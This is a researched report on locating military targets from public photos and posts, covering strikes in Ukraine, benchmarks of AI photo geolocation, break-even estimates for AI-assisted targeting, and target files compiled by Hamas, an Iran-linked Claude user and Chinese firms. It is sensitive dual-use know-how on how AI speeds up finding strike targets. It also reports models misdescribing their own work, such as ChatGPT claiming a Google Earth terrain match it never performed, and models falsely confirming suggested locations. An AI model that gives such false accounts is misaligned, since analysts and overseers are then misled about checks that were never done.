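On 16 July 2023 Ukraine's armed forces said they had destroyed a rocket store in Yuvileyne, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russian rocket storage point destroyed in Luhansk this morning* (2023). No source connects the strike with the photo, five months had passed, and one army's ministry may call a store what another calls a workshop. Molfar's concert pictures also came from Yuvileyne, so the photo was not the only post that pointed there. The repair base is at level 1.

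The most direct Ukrainian acknowledgement concerns a different Wagner site, its headquarters in Popasna. On 8 August 2022 Sergei Sreda, a pro-Kremlin war correspondent, posted pictures of his visit and revealed the address. Rockets hit the building on 14 August. Haidai wrote the next day that Ukrainian forces had hit a headquarters "pointed out by a representative of the Russian mass media". Meduza's *A well-aimed strike* (2022) compared Sreda's photos with a video of the ruins and found they showed the same building.

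This case is securely at level 2, because the address was public six days before the strike. Haidai's remark takes it close to level 4, but he was a regional governor, not the officer who chose the target, and he may have been mocking the correspondent, as he mocked the smokers of Donetsk. There is also doubt about whether the post was careless. The Moscow Times' *Ukraine Says Struck Wagner Mercenary Base in East* (2022) reports that, according to Sreda, Wagner had permitted it. Ruslan Leviev, founder of the Russian investigative group Conflict Intelligence Team, found it odd that even a careless correspondent would pose openly beside a headquarters. He wondered whether Russia was trying to draw out the HIMARS launchers and destroy them, which is a risk for any army that fires on what it sees in public posts, because its enemy can use those posts to choose where it fires.

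The search took hours in each of these cases where anyone has said how long it took. The delay from post to strike was two days at the training ground (according to Molfar's first account), six days in Popasna and more than a month in Donetsk. Faster matching could do less to shorten that delay than to help the people watching the channels, who must decide which of thousands of pictures to spend two and a half hours on.

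### The Makiivka barracks

On New Year's Day 2023 Ukrainian rockets destroyed a building full of Russian soldiers in Makiivka, in the occupied part of the Donetsk region. Russia's Defence Ministry first reported 63 dead and then 89, including a deputy regimental commander. It said the main reason for the strike was that soldiers had used mobile phones despite a ban, as Euronews' *Russia blames phones for the New Year's Day strike* (2023) reports. The ministry said this allowed Ukraine to determine the coordinates, according to a statement quoted in Meduza's *Russian authorities blame Makiivka strike on soldiers' cell phone use* (2023). Its account does not mention social media posts, although people often cite the strike as the deadliest example of careless posting.

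An enemy can estimate where a switched-on phone is from its radio signals, even if its owner never takes a picture. This is neither image geolocation nor location data, since nobody posts anything and the enemy does not need any coordinates recorded by the phone. Makiivka does not reach even level 1, because the ministry pointed to no photo or video.

The phone explanation is plausible. Kim, reporting for The New York Times, notes that Russian generals had talked over unsecured phones and radios earlier in the war, which let Ukraine find and kill at least one of them with his staff. But the explanation also suited the ministry. The Institute for the Study of War (2023), an American think tank, reported that Russian military bloggers used the official response to criticise the army's wider failings. Bloggers linked to Wagner said phones had played no part, and blamed the commanders who had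 put so many men in one building. Emily Ferris, a Russia specialist quoted in RUSI's *Sitting ducks?* (2023), called the role of phones "very hard to verify".

Ukraine's military said that about 400 soldiers had died but did not claim responsibility, and so did not explain how anyone had found the building. A Ukrainian military official told Task & Purpose that Ukraine had several ways of finding Russian troops besides their phones and posts, including a network of informants in occupied territory, but did not say how this target was chosen. An informant in Makiivka could have noticed hundreds of newly arrived soldiers even if none of them had a phone.

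## How accurately AI models locate photos

Molfar's analysts took about two and a half hours to find one base in Donetsk, and they already knew the city. Programs that estimate a location from a photo alone have existed since 2008, but for years they worked well mainly on landmarks. Today's general-purpose AI models do much better, although their scores depend heavily on the choice of test photos.

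### Lookalikes, map cells and clues

In 2008 the computer scientists James Hays and Alexei Efros published Im2GPS, a program that compared a new photo with a large collection of geotagged photos and returned the location of the closest match. Researchers call this approach retrieval. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) describes it as suited to landmarks but poor at covering the whole world, where too many places look alike. Retrieval also cannot return a location that has no photo in the collection.

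Classification methods divide the map into cells and train a neural network to pick the cell a photo belongs to. If a square cell is 50 km wide, the photo may be 35 km from its centre even when the network picks the right cell. Smaller cells are more precise, but if they are 1 km wide, most contain no training photos, so the network learns nothing about them.

Two later systems combined these ideas with CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on images paired with captions. GeoCLIP (2023) was trained to give a photo and its coordinates similar numerical descriptions, so it can compare a new photo with a long list of coordinates. PIGEON, which a Stanford team presented in 2024, picks a cell and then refines its guess by comparing the photo with known locations inside the cell. It won all six matches against a leading professional player of GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess where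 a street-level scene is.

Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, can locate photos without special training on maps. They use what their training data contained about road signs, roofs and vegetation, and can write out a series of clues before giving coordinates. Some can also search the web. *明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026), a test by fact-checkers at the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (The Paper), includes a photo from the Chilean coast. ChatGPT noticed the pier, searched the web, and found a government decree that mentions a pier, a promenade and a boathouse in Porvenir Bay. Gemini, Google's model, started from a lens-shaped cloud, which forms where strong, moist wind crosses mountains near the sea.

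Fact-checkers use both methods. They find searching faster when a picture shows a building or other structure, but if the first candidate is wrong, further searching tends to turn up more support for it. The evidence on whether tools help AI models is also mixed. *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities*, a 2025 study on street-level pictures, found that tools cut the distance error by up to 30.6 per cent, while *Where on Earth?* (2025) found that web search and longer reasoning do not reliably help when a picture has few clues.

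A program can also combine these approaches. Geo-Sleuth, an open-source program that The Paper tested, shortlists candidate places, compares the photo with satellite and street-level pictures of them, and then passes only the few best matches to a language model.

Im2GPS3k, a set of about 3,000 photos from the photo-sharing site Flickr, allows a rough comparison of the approaches. *SpotAgent* (2026) lists two retrieval methods, one from 2017 that placed 7.2 per cent of the photos within 1 km and one from 2024 that placed 16.7 per cent. SpotAgent itself, which does not use a collection of geotagged photos, placed 14.1 per cent. Grainge and colleagues got 19.1 per cent from GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model from OpenAI.

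### Anthropic's test of 6,000 photos

Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, published the most detailed figures for recent models in *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* on 10 September 2026. Its researchers took geotagged Flickr photos, removed those that nobody could place, such as extreme close-ups, and balanced the rest across the continents. They hid the geotags and had each model locate 6,000 photos without reverse image search or any other tool.

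They report each model's median distance error and the share of photos it places within 1 km of the true location. Half of a model's guesses are closer to the true location than its median error. For comparison, they used results from 458 GeoGuessr duels, which the Stanford team behind PIGEON had collected.

| Model or group of players | Median distance error | Share within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% |
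| Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% |
| GeoGuessr Champion Division (top 0.01% of players) | 151 km | no figure |
| GeoGuessr Master Division | 174 km | no figure |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% |
| GeoGuessr Gold Division | 1,714 km | no figure |

Kimi K3 comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the other four models are Anthropic's own. Kimi K3 is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and run it where the developer can neither monitor nor withdraw it. Its median error matches Sonnet 5's, but it placed 1.7 times as many photos within a kilometre. It placed almost as many within that distance as Opus 5, whose median error is less than half as large. The share within 1 km matters more for finding a particular building, and by that measure Kimi K3 was much closer to the best commercial models than its median error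 suggests.

Mythos 5 correctly placed a photo of a pub called the Stag's Head in Cape Town. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 associated it with a better-known pub of the same name in New Zealand, and Sonnet 5 answered Wellington while Opus 5 answered Melbourne. One wrong association early on can put the answer thousands of kilometres off, so a model can make many near-perfect guesses and still have a poor median error.

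Anthropic concludes that the best models are "approaching superhuman capabilities for geolocating outdoor photos". The company acknowledges that its comparison with GeoGuessr players is loose. The players could turn and move within Street View scenes, which gave them more information than a single photo. But Street View scenes come from roads, many of them dull, whereas people post photos to Flickr because they saw something interesting. Duels also put players under time pressure. The first difference favors the players and the other two favor the models, and nobody has tested human experts on the 6,000 photos. GeoGuessr also differs from the work of investigators, who can search satellite imagery for as long as they like.

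The photos had been public for years, so a model might have memorised some of them. Anthropic repeated the test with photos from after the models' knowledge cutoff and found a similar distribution of results. Its evaluations mostly resemble a search for people in large urban areas. They do not test finding a location almost immediately on a thinly populated battlefield, which Anthropic left for future research.

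### How much ground an error leaves

If a model's guess is off by at most *r* kilometres, the photo was taken within a circle of π*r*² square kilometres around the guess. That circle covers about 3 square kilometres for a 1 km error and nearly 2,000 for a 25 km error. The best model in Anthropic's test had a median error of 37 km, which gives a circle of about 4,300 square kilometres. Kimi K3's median error of 385 km gives one of about 466,000 square kilometres, equal to most of Ukraine's area.

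Even a guess within 1 km, the best category, is too imprecise for a strike on a single building. It leaves a circle of about 3 square kilometres, and a workshop of 50 by 20 metres takes up about a three-thousandth of that. But it does remove most of the searching. The Donetsk and Luhansk regions, which Jarvis and Taylor had to search to locate their drone video, have a combined area of about 53,000 square kilometres. A guess within 25 km would have cut that to about a twenty-seventh, and a guess within 1 km to about a seventeen-thousandth. Someone would still have had to match the video to an exact place, but within an area that fits on one screen.

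The match also exposes wrong guesses, so a model that is usually wrong can still save time. Suppose an analyst takes ten minutes to check the ground around each guess, and 23.7 per cent of the guesses are within 1 km, as Mythos Preview's were. Checking a thousand photos then takes 167 hours and yields 237 locations. That is about 42 minutes per location, less than a third of the time Molfar's analysts spent on the base in Donetsk. If only 2 per cent of the guesses are that close, each location takes more than eight hours, and the analyst would do better without the model. If a search by hand takes two and a half hours, the model saves time when more than about one guess in 15 is within 1 km.

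The ten-minute figure is an assumption, and a field or a row of identical houses would take much longer to check. Still, the calculation shows that military usefulness depends on how often the model gets close on the pictures an army actually has, and on whether the analyst can tell in advance which guesses are worth checking.

### Bellingcat's rounds of tests

The investigative group Bellingcat, whose members locate photos for a living, checked Anthropic's claim. Postma and Ramalho (2026), in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, gave each system 52 photos that had never appeared online and asked for one set of coordinates for each. They tested commercial models from five companies, open-weight Kimi models, the geolocation service GeoSeer and the older model GeoCLIP.

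Several models placed at least 10 of the 52 photos within 1 km, and the best of them placed more than half within 25 km. Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. Ten out of 52 is 19 per cent, close to what Anthropic found for its stronger models, which is reassuring because the photos and testers were different. With so few photos, though, a model that scored 10 could have a true rate between about 11 and 32 per cent. Postma and Ramalho concluded that some models were very good at finding the general area but that none came close to reliably finding the exact spot.

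They scored the answers in two ways because the usual score hides the difference that matters to them. The Stanford team had worked out GeoGuessr's formula, which gives a guess *d* kilometres off the mark

*5000 × e^(−d/1492.7)*

points. A guess 2,000 km away earns about 1,310 points and one 200 km away about 4,370, so the score rewards finding the right part of the world. But a guess 5 km away earns 4,983 and one 500 metres away earns 4,998, practically the same. Bellingcat's second score runs from 0 to 100 on a logarithmic scale, on which an improvement from 5 km to 500 metres counts as much as one from 500 km to 50 km.

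Which tool ranks first can depend on how accuracy is scored. The Paper gave six tools ten photos from colleagues' phones, taken in ten countries. ChatGPT had the smallest median error, 0.39 km, and placed six photos within 1 km. But it missed three by more than 25 km, and it scored fewer GeoGuessr points than GeoSeer and the Chinese chatbot Doubao, which were less precise on most photos but more consistent. The Paper's fact-checkers ran the test only once and warned that chance may have affected the results.

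Bellingcat had run two earlier tests in 2025, described in *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, which the Global Investigative Journalism Network reprinted. In June it used 25 of its own holiday photos and graded the answers from 0 to 10. OpenAI's o4-mini-high came first, and Google Lens, an ordinary reverse image search, beat most of the AI models. In August Bellingcat dropped five photos it had since published and tested 24 models. Google's AI Mode came first, and the newly released GPT-5 did considerably worse than o4-mini-high, which OpenAI had withdrawn when GPT-5 came out.

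One of the August photos showed a beach hotel in Noordwijk, in the Netherlands, with a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. Only AI Mode named the right town. Most of the earlier models had chosen Scheveningen, a Dutch resort with a better-known Ferris wheel, and two GPT-5 versions answered France.

Bellingcat used harder photos and different scoring in the 2026 test, so the change since those rounds can't be put into one number. It still judges that the models have improved markedly. Developers can change or withdraw commercial models, as users found when they lost access to o4-mini-high, but a downloaded open-weight model stays the same.

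### Why the same model can score 61 or 19 per cent

Grainge and colleagues tested 25 models on four sets of photos, and the type of photo affected accuracy more than almost any other factor. GPT-4.1 placed 61 per cent of photos within 1 km of their true location on GPTGeoChat, a set made to resemble social media posts, compared with 23.2 per cent on the original Im2GPS set and 19.1 per cent on Im2GPS3k. On street-level pictures from around the world, it placed only 11.6 per cent within 100 km.

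The 61 per cent figure is the one most likely to alarm soldiers, but it may not hold for their photos. About 85 per cent of the GPTGeoChat pictures contain readable text, and about half come from the United States. A shop sign can be enough to identify a location, but a soldier's selfie beside a tent may contain no text.

Models are much less accurate without such clues. *TimeSpot* (Wasi, Ridoy and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 1,455 photos from 80 countries, chosen to avoid landmarks and text. The best models named the right country 77.6 per cent of the time, but the median error was 893 km. The models were mostly from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones would probably do better. The best model got the time of day right in only about a third of the photos.

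Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Doxing via the Lens*, took 500 photos in California with their own phones, many of them selfies or pictures of houses, and compared 13 models with 268 people who had little experience of geolocation. They used a stricter threshold of 564 metres, which is how Californian privacy law defines a precise location and covers about a third of the area of a circle with a 1 km radius. Gemini 2.5 Pro placed 19.7 per cent of the photos within that distance, GPT-5 17.4 per cent, the open-weight Llama 4 Maverick 7.5 per cent and the people 6.0 per cent.

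The human volunteers in that test had a median error of 37.2 km, close to Mythos Preview's median of 37.0 km in Anthropic's test. The volunteers were weaker than the model but had an easier task, because their photos all came from a handful of urban areas in one state. Anybody who recognised Los Angeles was already within a few dozen kilometres. Human baselines vary as much as model scores do. *GeoAgent* (2026), which had models move through street scenes, used a human reference with a median error of 996 km.

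Refusals also distort the figures, because a median usually covers only the photos a model answered. In the Californian test, GPT-4o had a median error of 0.4 km, compared with 4.35 km for GPT-5, but it answered only 13 per cent of the time. It placed 6 per cent of all the photos within 564 metres, the same share as the volunteers. Grainge and colleagues got no usable answer from OpenAI's o4-mini 61 per cent of the time. A missing answer may reflect a developer's safeguards or a failure to give coordinates in the required format, and neither shows that the model could not have located the photo.

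An odd result in *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) probably has a similar cause. Gemini 3 Flash placed 18.5 per cent of the Im2GPS3k photos within 10 km but only 29.2 per cent within 2,000 km. A model that places so many photos within 10 km should place far more within 2,000 km, so many of its answers were probably missing or unreadable. In GeoAgent's street scenes, the same model had a median error of 5 km and beat all the others. Unlimited exploration brought no meaningful gain over limited movement, so freedom to move further didn't explain much of that performance.

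Finally, testers differ in what they tell the model. *GeoContext* (2026) supplied a reference point near each photo, and Opus 5 placed 52.6 per cent of photos within 1 km of their true location, against 18.0 per cent in Anthropic's test without hints. Part of the gain is an artefact, because a model can score a hit by repeating a reference point that is within a kilometre of the photo. One small open-weight model repeated the reference point in 42.3 per cent of its answers, while Opus 5 and Google's Gemini Flash, the two most accurate models, did so far less often. In wartime, a caption or a unit's name often provides a similar hint, though usually a much vaguer one.

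Scores on public photo sets may also overstate a system's accuracy, because it may have seen the photos during training. GeoSeer advertises that it places 67 per cent of Im2GPS3k photos within 1 km, more than three times GPT-4.1's result, but in The Paper's test on private photos it was slightly less precise than ChatGPT on most of them. Di Gisi, Fenza and colleagues point out in *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Closed-World Image Geolocation* that researchers rarely test models on photos outside public datasets. Results on unpublished photos, like Bellingcat's, therefore deserve more weight than the small number of photos suggests.

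### Whether a model can tell which answers are right

To check the most likely guesses first, an analyst with a thousand of them needs a calibrated model, meaning that when it reports 80 per cent confidence, it is right about 80 per cent of the time. Wasi and colleagues found the models they tested overconfident, especially at finer scales, where a targeter would most need the confidence figure. In Bellingcat's 2025 rounds, most models invented an answer at least once, and even the best sometimes gave a wrong location with confidence.

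Reading the model's explanation is of limited help. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) compares 800 explanations from champion GeoGuessr players, including the reigning world champion, with models' explanations of the same scenes. Large commercial models located the scenes as well as the experts did but were worse at identifying the evidence in the picture, even when they got the location right. Small open-weight models' explanations were only slightly better than those made up by a language model that was given the location but not the picture.

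A model's account of how it located a photo can also be wrong. The Paper's fact-checkers note that the account may list map tools the model didn't have full access to. When asked afterwards, ChatGPT responded that it had not actually used Google Earth to match the terrain. An analyst who trusted such an account would believe in a check that was never done.

Asking a model to confirm a location is also unreliable. GeoContext found that models falsely confirm claims about where a photo was taken. An officer who suspects that a picture shows a certain depot, and asks a model whether it does, may get a yes even if the suspicion is wrong. Investigators can discount a doubtful caption, but if a model relies on such hints, someone would need to withhold them from it.

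Agreement between systems may be a better sign that a location is correct than any one system's confidence. In The Paper's test, all six tools placed one Spanish street photo within 1 km. The photo that the fact-checkers had rated easiest, taken beside the Hall of Justice in Los Angeles, ranked only seventh of ten in the tools' results, mainly because Gemini placed it in Japan. Anyone comparing the answers would have spotted the disagreement immediately. But ten photos are too few to prove much, and models that learned from similar data may well make the same mistake.

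Matching a photo against reference imagery is still the most reliable check. Bellingcat founder Eliot Higgins compared the new models to an electric whisk (reposted in Willison, 2025). He wrote that it is "just the same job done quicker" and that the cook still has to check the result.

### War footage

There seems to be no published test of how well models locate photos from a war zone, and their true accuracy could easily be above or below the break-even rate of one good guess in 15.

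Models will probably do worse on photos from the war in Ukraine than on Flickr photos, because shelling destroys landmarks, soldiers photograph trenches, woods and the insides of garages, and street-level pictures of Ukraine are scarce or old. But an army's analyst usually knows roughly where the front is and which units fight there, and may have a dozen clips of the same yard. None of the big tests gives models that kind of material.

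A study of satellite imagery raises doubts about whether models can judge damage after a strike. In *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage*, Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026) showed 27 models images from 43 disasters, such as the 2020 explosion in the port of Beirut and the 2021 earthquake in Haiti. For each place, they used one image from before the disaster, with every building intact, and one from after it that showed damage. They asked the models whether the buildings were damaged, and varied only a sentence that named the place.

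Without the sentence, models reported damage in 7.4 per cent of the intact scenes. Naming the place raised this to 12.6 per cent, and adding the date of the disaster raised it to 21.6 per cent. Naming a place without a well-known disaster lowered false alarms to 2.5 per cent, but the models also found real damage less often, in 54.5 per cent of cases instead of 68.5. Showing the before and after pictures together, as analysts normally view them, made the effect of the place name about three times as large. Models given no place name also reported more damage when they inferred that a scene was in a country affected by conflict.

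These images were taken from above and mostly showed disasters unrelated to war, so the numbers don't apply to a bystander's photo of a burning depot. But anyone assessing a strike knows where the weapon was aimed and would naturally give the model the place and date. If models lean towards reporting damage under those conditions, an army relying on them might believe it had destroyed a building it had missed.

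### The price of an analyst's time

Anthropic argues that the cost of analysis, more than secrecy, has protected most people and facilities from intelligence targeting. The material needed to find them is often online or for sale, but few people can read it, compare it and draw conclusions from it well. In another of its tests, Anthropic had models link accounts belonging to the same person in invented social media posts from two protest movements. A typical case ran to about 37,000 words, which would take a person two and a half hours just to read. Mythos Preview finished its whole assessment in about 11 minutes.

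The Ukrainian cases fit this argument fairly well. Once pictures of the Pyatnashka base and the Kyiv workshop were public, neither place was secret in any useful sense. Most other places were protected because Molfar had a limited number of analysts, who could justify spending an afternoon on a headquarters but usually not on an ordinary soldier's selfie.

Wasi and colleagues spent about $1,450 running all their commercial models on 1,455 photos, or roughly a dollar a photo for all the models combined. At that price, an army could run the models on every photo it collects.

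Anthropic did not measure how much its models would help a real attacker, and it expects weapons and other material to remain the limit in many cases. A general staff that already has satellites and informants is often limited by how many missiles it has. The change may be larger for a small armed group that has a few drones but no trained analysts, and that until now could not search a region for a building seen in a video.

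Even for such a group, checking the model's guess against reference imagery still takes time. Attackers who do not mind hitting the wrong building can skip that check, so they save the most time.

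## Target files compiled from public sources, by hand and with AI

Hamas, the Palestinian armed group that governed Gaza, had enough analysts to read soldiers' posts in bulk. For about five years before it attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023, its intelligence staff followed Israeli soldiers online and used their pictures to work out the layout of army bases near the border. In 2026 several Chinese companies and an Iran-linked user of Anthropic's Claude also used public material to compile files on American forces, but gave part of the work to AI. Comparing these cases gives some idea of how much labour AI saves in compiling a file on a target, as opposed to locating one photo.

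### The plan for Nahal Oz

The best-documented of Hamas's files concerns Nahal Oz, a base 850 metres from the Gaza fence, where the attackers killed 53 soldiers and took 10 captive. The Israeli army released its inquiry into the battle in March 2025. Its investigators had Hamas's plan for taking the base, found in Jabalia, in northern Gaza. According to Ynetnews' *Lone guard, breached fence, abandoned posts*, the planners used hundreds of photos and videos that soldiers had uploaded from inside the base, as well as drone flights and press reports about the army's changing defences.

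Most of these pictures were probably ordinary. The Jerusalem Post mentions snapshots that soldiers took beside a building on their first or last day at a post. Hamas used the pictures to locate things inside the base, which its fighters could already see from Gaza. Shoval (2025), in *15 minutes that sealed Nahal Oz's fate*, describes captured diagrams that marked the shelters, generators and security cameras, and writes that Hamas knew who slept in which room. Matching the snapshots took more patience than skill because the compound was already known.

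The army's investigators concluded that Hamas had not needed any spies, according to The Jerusalem Post, but photos were not its only source. Hamas also watched the base from Shuja'iyya, a neighbourhood of Gaza City that overlooks it. The most important number in the plan was the 15 minutes Hamas expected a tank to take to reach the base, and its men had also watched Israeli drills to time the reinforcements. Israel Hayom's *The road to Oct 7* (2024) adds that Hamas had access to dozens of hacked internet cameras. The photos were probably a major source for the base's interior, since nobody can see from a distant rooftop which room a commander sleeps in.

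Knowing the interior may not have decided the battle. A cruder plan might also have worked, because one sentry was guarding the base that morning, only 81 of the 162 soldiers there were fighters, and nobody had ever practised defending it against a ground assault.

On the four-level scale, Nahal Oz is at level 4, because the attackers' plan shows where their information came from. The public knows the plan only from the army's description, and the army was the losing side. But its investigators did not use the photos to excuse the commanders, and the colonel in charge recommended measures against senior officers, possibly including dismissal. That makes their account more believable than that of the Russian ministry, which mainly blamed the soldiers' phones for Makiivka.

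### Where the figure of 100,000 soldiers comes from

The larger figures in news stories about Hamas's research come from Doron Kadosh, a correspondent for Israel's Army Radio, not from the Nahal Oz inquiry. According to JNS's *Hamas followed 100,000 IDF soldiers online before Oct. 7 attacks*, he reported in November 2025 that Hamas had followed 100,000 soldiers and that some 2,500 of its members had gathered data over five years. The Jerusalem Post printed these figures and the inquiry's findings in the same article, so it is easy to assume they share a source. Israel National News attributes the 100,000 to "IDF assessments", so the number does seem to come from the army, but it is an estimate that outsiders cannot check.

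The staff figure is even less certain. JNS reports that the 2,500 took part in gathering data online, while Israel National News gives 2,500 as the size of Hamas's whole military intelligence network. A rough calculation supports the second account. If 100,000 people each posted once a week, reading every post for a minute would take about 87,000 hours a year, or the work of about 50 people. At ten posts a week each, it would take about 500 people. Either most of the 2,500 did something else, or reading posts was a small part of their job.

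According to Kadosh's report, Hamas members also set up fake accounts to befriend soldiers whose profiles were private, and joined WhatsApp groups, including one for recruits to the Egoz commando unit. They followed some soldiers from recruitment until they became commanders. They wrote daily reports on the positions of platoons and air-defence batteries, and built full-scale models and virtual-reality simulations in which fighters rehearsed. They also reconstructed the inside of a Merkava tank. On 7 October fighters disabled several tanks but could not restart them to drive them into Gaza.

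Israeli intelligence knew about some of this. All Israel News' *Hamas mined Israeli social media for years, collecting intel on IDF bases* reports that most officials dismissed the training as "showmanship". They changed their minds after interrogating prisoners and after troops found a tunnel in early 2024 that held the maps, simulators and intelligence reports. An air force officer told Kadosh that Hamas knew his base better than he did.

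### An Iran-linked account and the US Navy

In September 2026 Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) disclosed a case it labels GTG-30005. An Iran-linked user had used Claude to compile what the company calls targeting handbooks on US naval forces. Claude helped the user write a program that collected public material, which included:

- a roster of American personnel, taken from the captions of public military photographs;
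- the identifiers that ships and aircraft broadcast from their transponders;
- scripts for querying commercial satellite imagery;
- a list of public websites that reveal naval movements.

The photographs were useful because military photographers often name their subjects in the accompanying text, and the program gathered those names. Anthropic does not report that anyone inferred a location from the pixels, which is the skill its accuracy test measured. Without a located image, the case does not reach even level 1.

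A roster compiled from photo captions shows who was serving on a ship at the time of each photo, so it goes out of date as crews change. It would not help aim a missile, but it might help someone impersonate a sailor or choose whom to hack. The same user also had Claude catalogue known security flaws in satellite terminals and other types of equipment that ships carry. Anthropic does not explain what the roster was for, so these possible uses are a guess.

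Transponder identifiers are closer to targeting because they let a program pick one ship out of public tracking data. But a warship's crew can switch the transponder off, and a ship moving at 20 knots can be anywhere within about 220 kilometres of where a satellite saw it six hours earlier, an area of some 155,000 square kilometres. Someone using a handbook that lists where to look would still have to find the ship's current position.

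Anthropic does not say whether the handbooks reached a military unit or contributed to a strike, how many people worked on them, how long they took or whether the entries were correct. It banned the account and informed government authorities. The account had also been used to develop software for Iranian state systems, including parts of a mass-surveillance platform. This makes an official customer more likely, though a contractor could also have compiled the handbooks in the hope of finding one.

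### Chinese firms that published American deployments

The United States and Israel began Operation Epic Fury, an air campaign against Iran, on 28 February 2026. In the days before, MizarVision, a company in Hangzhou, posted satellite pictures of the forces gathering for it, in which its software had labelled individual aircraft and air-defence systems. *US Intelligence Says Chinese Satellite Imagery of Bases Is Helping Iran* (Zwartz and Calderwood, 2026, for Australia's ABC) counts at least half a dozen posts on Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia in the last week before the war. One showed the base's Patriot air-defence systems and another showed dozens of aircraft. NDTV's *China's Eyes In Space Exposed US War Machine Before 1st Bomb Fell* describes a picture of about 11 F-22 fighters at Ovda, in Israel.

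Nobody had to geolocate these pictures, because a satellite operator knows where its camera was pointing. The AI found and identified the objects in them. Asia Times credits such software with cutting the time between a satellite pass and a finished analysis from days to hours. It also reports that MizarVision kept posting during the war, including damage assessments after Iranian strikes on Al Udeid, a base in Qatar. Anyone, including Iran, could use these to judge the effect of the strikes.

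MizarVision owns no satellites. *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces*, a Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, found that some of MizarVision's pictures seem to come from the American company Vantor and the European company Airbus. Vantor said it sells no imagery to Chinese entities. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, believes MizarVision buys much of its imagery from Jilin, a Chinese satellite constellation. A person in China's private defence industry said MizarVision has no real-time access to American imagery.

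A second Hangzhou firm, Jing'an Technology, said it had recorded more than 100,000 military movements by ships and aircraft within days in late January and early February. That seems like too many to log by hand, but a "movement" may be just a position broadcast by a transponder, which ordinary software can count. Jing'an also published what it described as a recording of two American stealth bombers talking to each other. US officials and former analysts doubted that the firm could intercept such traffic, and it later deleted the recording.

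The known evidence linking MizarVision to the Chinese military is suggestive but limited. The company holds the certificate that firms need to supply the People's Liberation Army, but this doesn't show that it does so. The government owns 5.5 per cent of it, a small stake by Chinese standards according to Bethany Allen of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. Michael Dahm, a China specialist at George Washington University's Elliott School, told the ABC that giving imagery away is bad business, and that if it continues he would suspect that someone is financing it. China's foreign ministry called the releases "a routine market practice".

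The free pictures may simply have been publicity, since pictures of American bombers could get a lot of attention for a young firm that wants customers and engineers. After the US government sanctioned three Chinese companies over such imagery in May, one of them used the sanctions as a hiring advertisement, according to IBTimes UK's *Chinese Firms Used AI Satellites to Show Iran Exactly Where US Troops*.

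### Whether the posts helped Iran

A source in the US Defense Intelligence Agency told Zwartz and Calderwood that Iran's Revolutionary Guards monitored MizarVision's material and that equipment identified in it "clearly became targets". An Australia-based US government source confirmed the classified assessment. These accounts would put the case at level 3, but they come from anonymous officials on the side under attack.

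Iranian retaliation hit Prince Sultan less than 48 hours after the post of 27 February, but there were at least six posts in a week, so the timing is little evidence that the post influenced the strike. Nobody seems to have compared how often Iran hit labelled aircraft with how often it hit similar unlabelled ones, and Asia Times calls the question of influence "unresolved by public evidence".

Iran also had other sources. On 8 May, the U.S. State Department's *Disrupting Iran's Overseas Military Procurement Networks* (2026) said MizarVision had published open-source images. It accused another Chinese company, The Earth Eye, of providing satellite imagery to Iran, and a Chinese satellite operator, Chang Guang, of collecting pictures of American and allied bases to meet Iranian requests. In August, the State Department's *United States Implements Operation Economic Outcast with Sanctions Targeting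 Iran's Military Activities* (2026) said an Iranian firm, Dadenegar, had supported targeting and battle-damage assessment, partly with commercial Chinese imagery. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran reportedly used Russian satellites to target US bases in Middle East* describes Russian satellites as another possible source.

An army that can order a new picture of a base has less use for someone else's post about it, though it might still use the post to decide which base to photograph next.

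Experts disagree about how useful the labels are. Zwartz (2026), in *Chinese AI Helping Iran Target US Forces with 'Incredible Precision'*, quotes Fedasiuk as saying that before the war Iran could not label American equipment in near real time. Gus McLachlan, a retired Australian major general, said that any object left in one spot for 24 hours could now be vulnerable. Neither had seen the classified assessment, and McLachlan has a financial interest in DroneShield, an Australian defence company.

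Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, suspects the firms' claims are for show. He thinks Chinese intelligence came under pressure after the American operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, surprised Beijing, and that companies boasting of seeing every American aircraft help relieve that pressure. MizarVision claims to have tracked the build-up to that operation "months in advance". It could have done so and Beijing could still have been surprised, because pictures of ships assembling do not reveal their orders.

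### Staff, time and output

| | Hamas | Iran-linked Claude user | MizarVision |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | up to 2,500, probably the whole intelligence network | not disclosed | fewer than 200 employees |
| Time | about five years | not disclosed | hours from satellite pass to analysis |
| Output | base layouts, daily reports, simulators | handbooks on US naval forces | labelled pictures of aircraft, ships and air defences |
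| Reported use of AI | none | writing the collection program, collecting and analysing data | recognising objects in satellite images |
| Evidence of military use | captured plan | none | anonymous US officials |

The ratio of 2,500 to 200 does not measure how much labour AI saves, because Hamas employed people to get into private accounts and build training models, which MizarVision did not attempt. MizarVision also used images from satellites that others had built and paid for.

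AI saves work in reading and sorting. Anthropic describes another user, linked to the Chinese government, who ran four streams of dossiers on religious figures at once, which the company compares to the output of a team of analysts. A different Iran-linked user automated the profiling of hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora, starting from an existing list. The Israeli army now also uses an AI system, Morpheus, to read soldiers' posts. All Israel News reports that Morpheus can monitor about 170,000 public accounts, more than Hamas is said to have followed, and that it flagged thousands of cases before it was fully in service.

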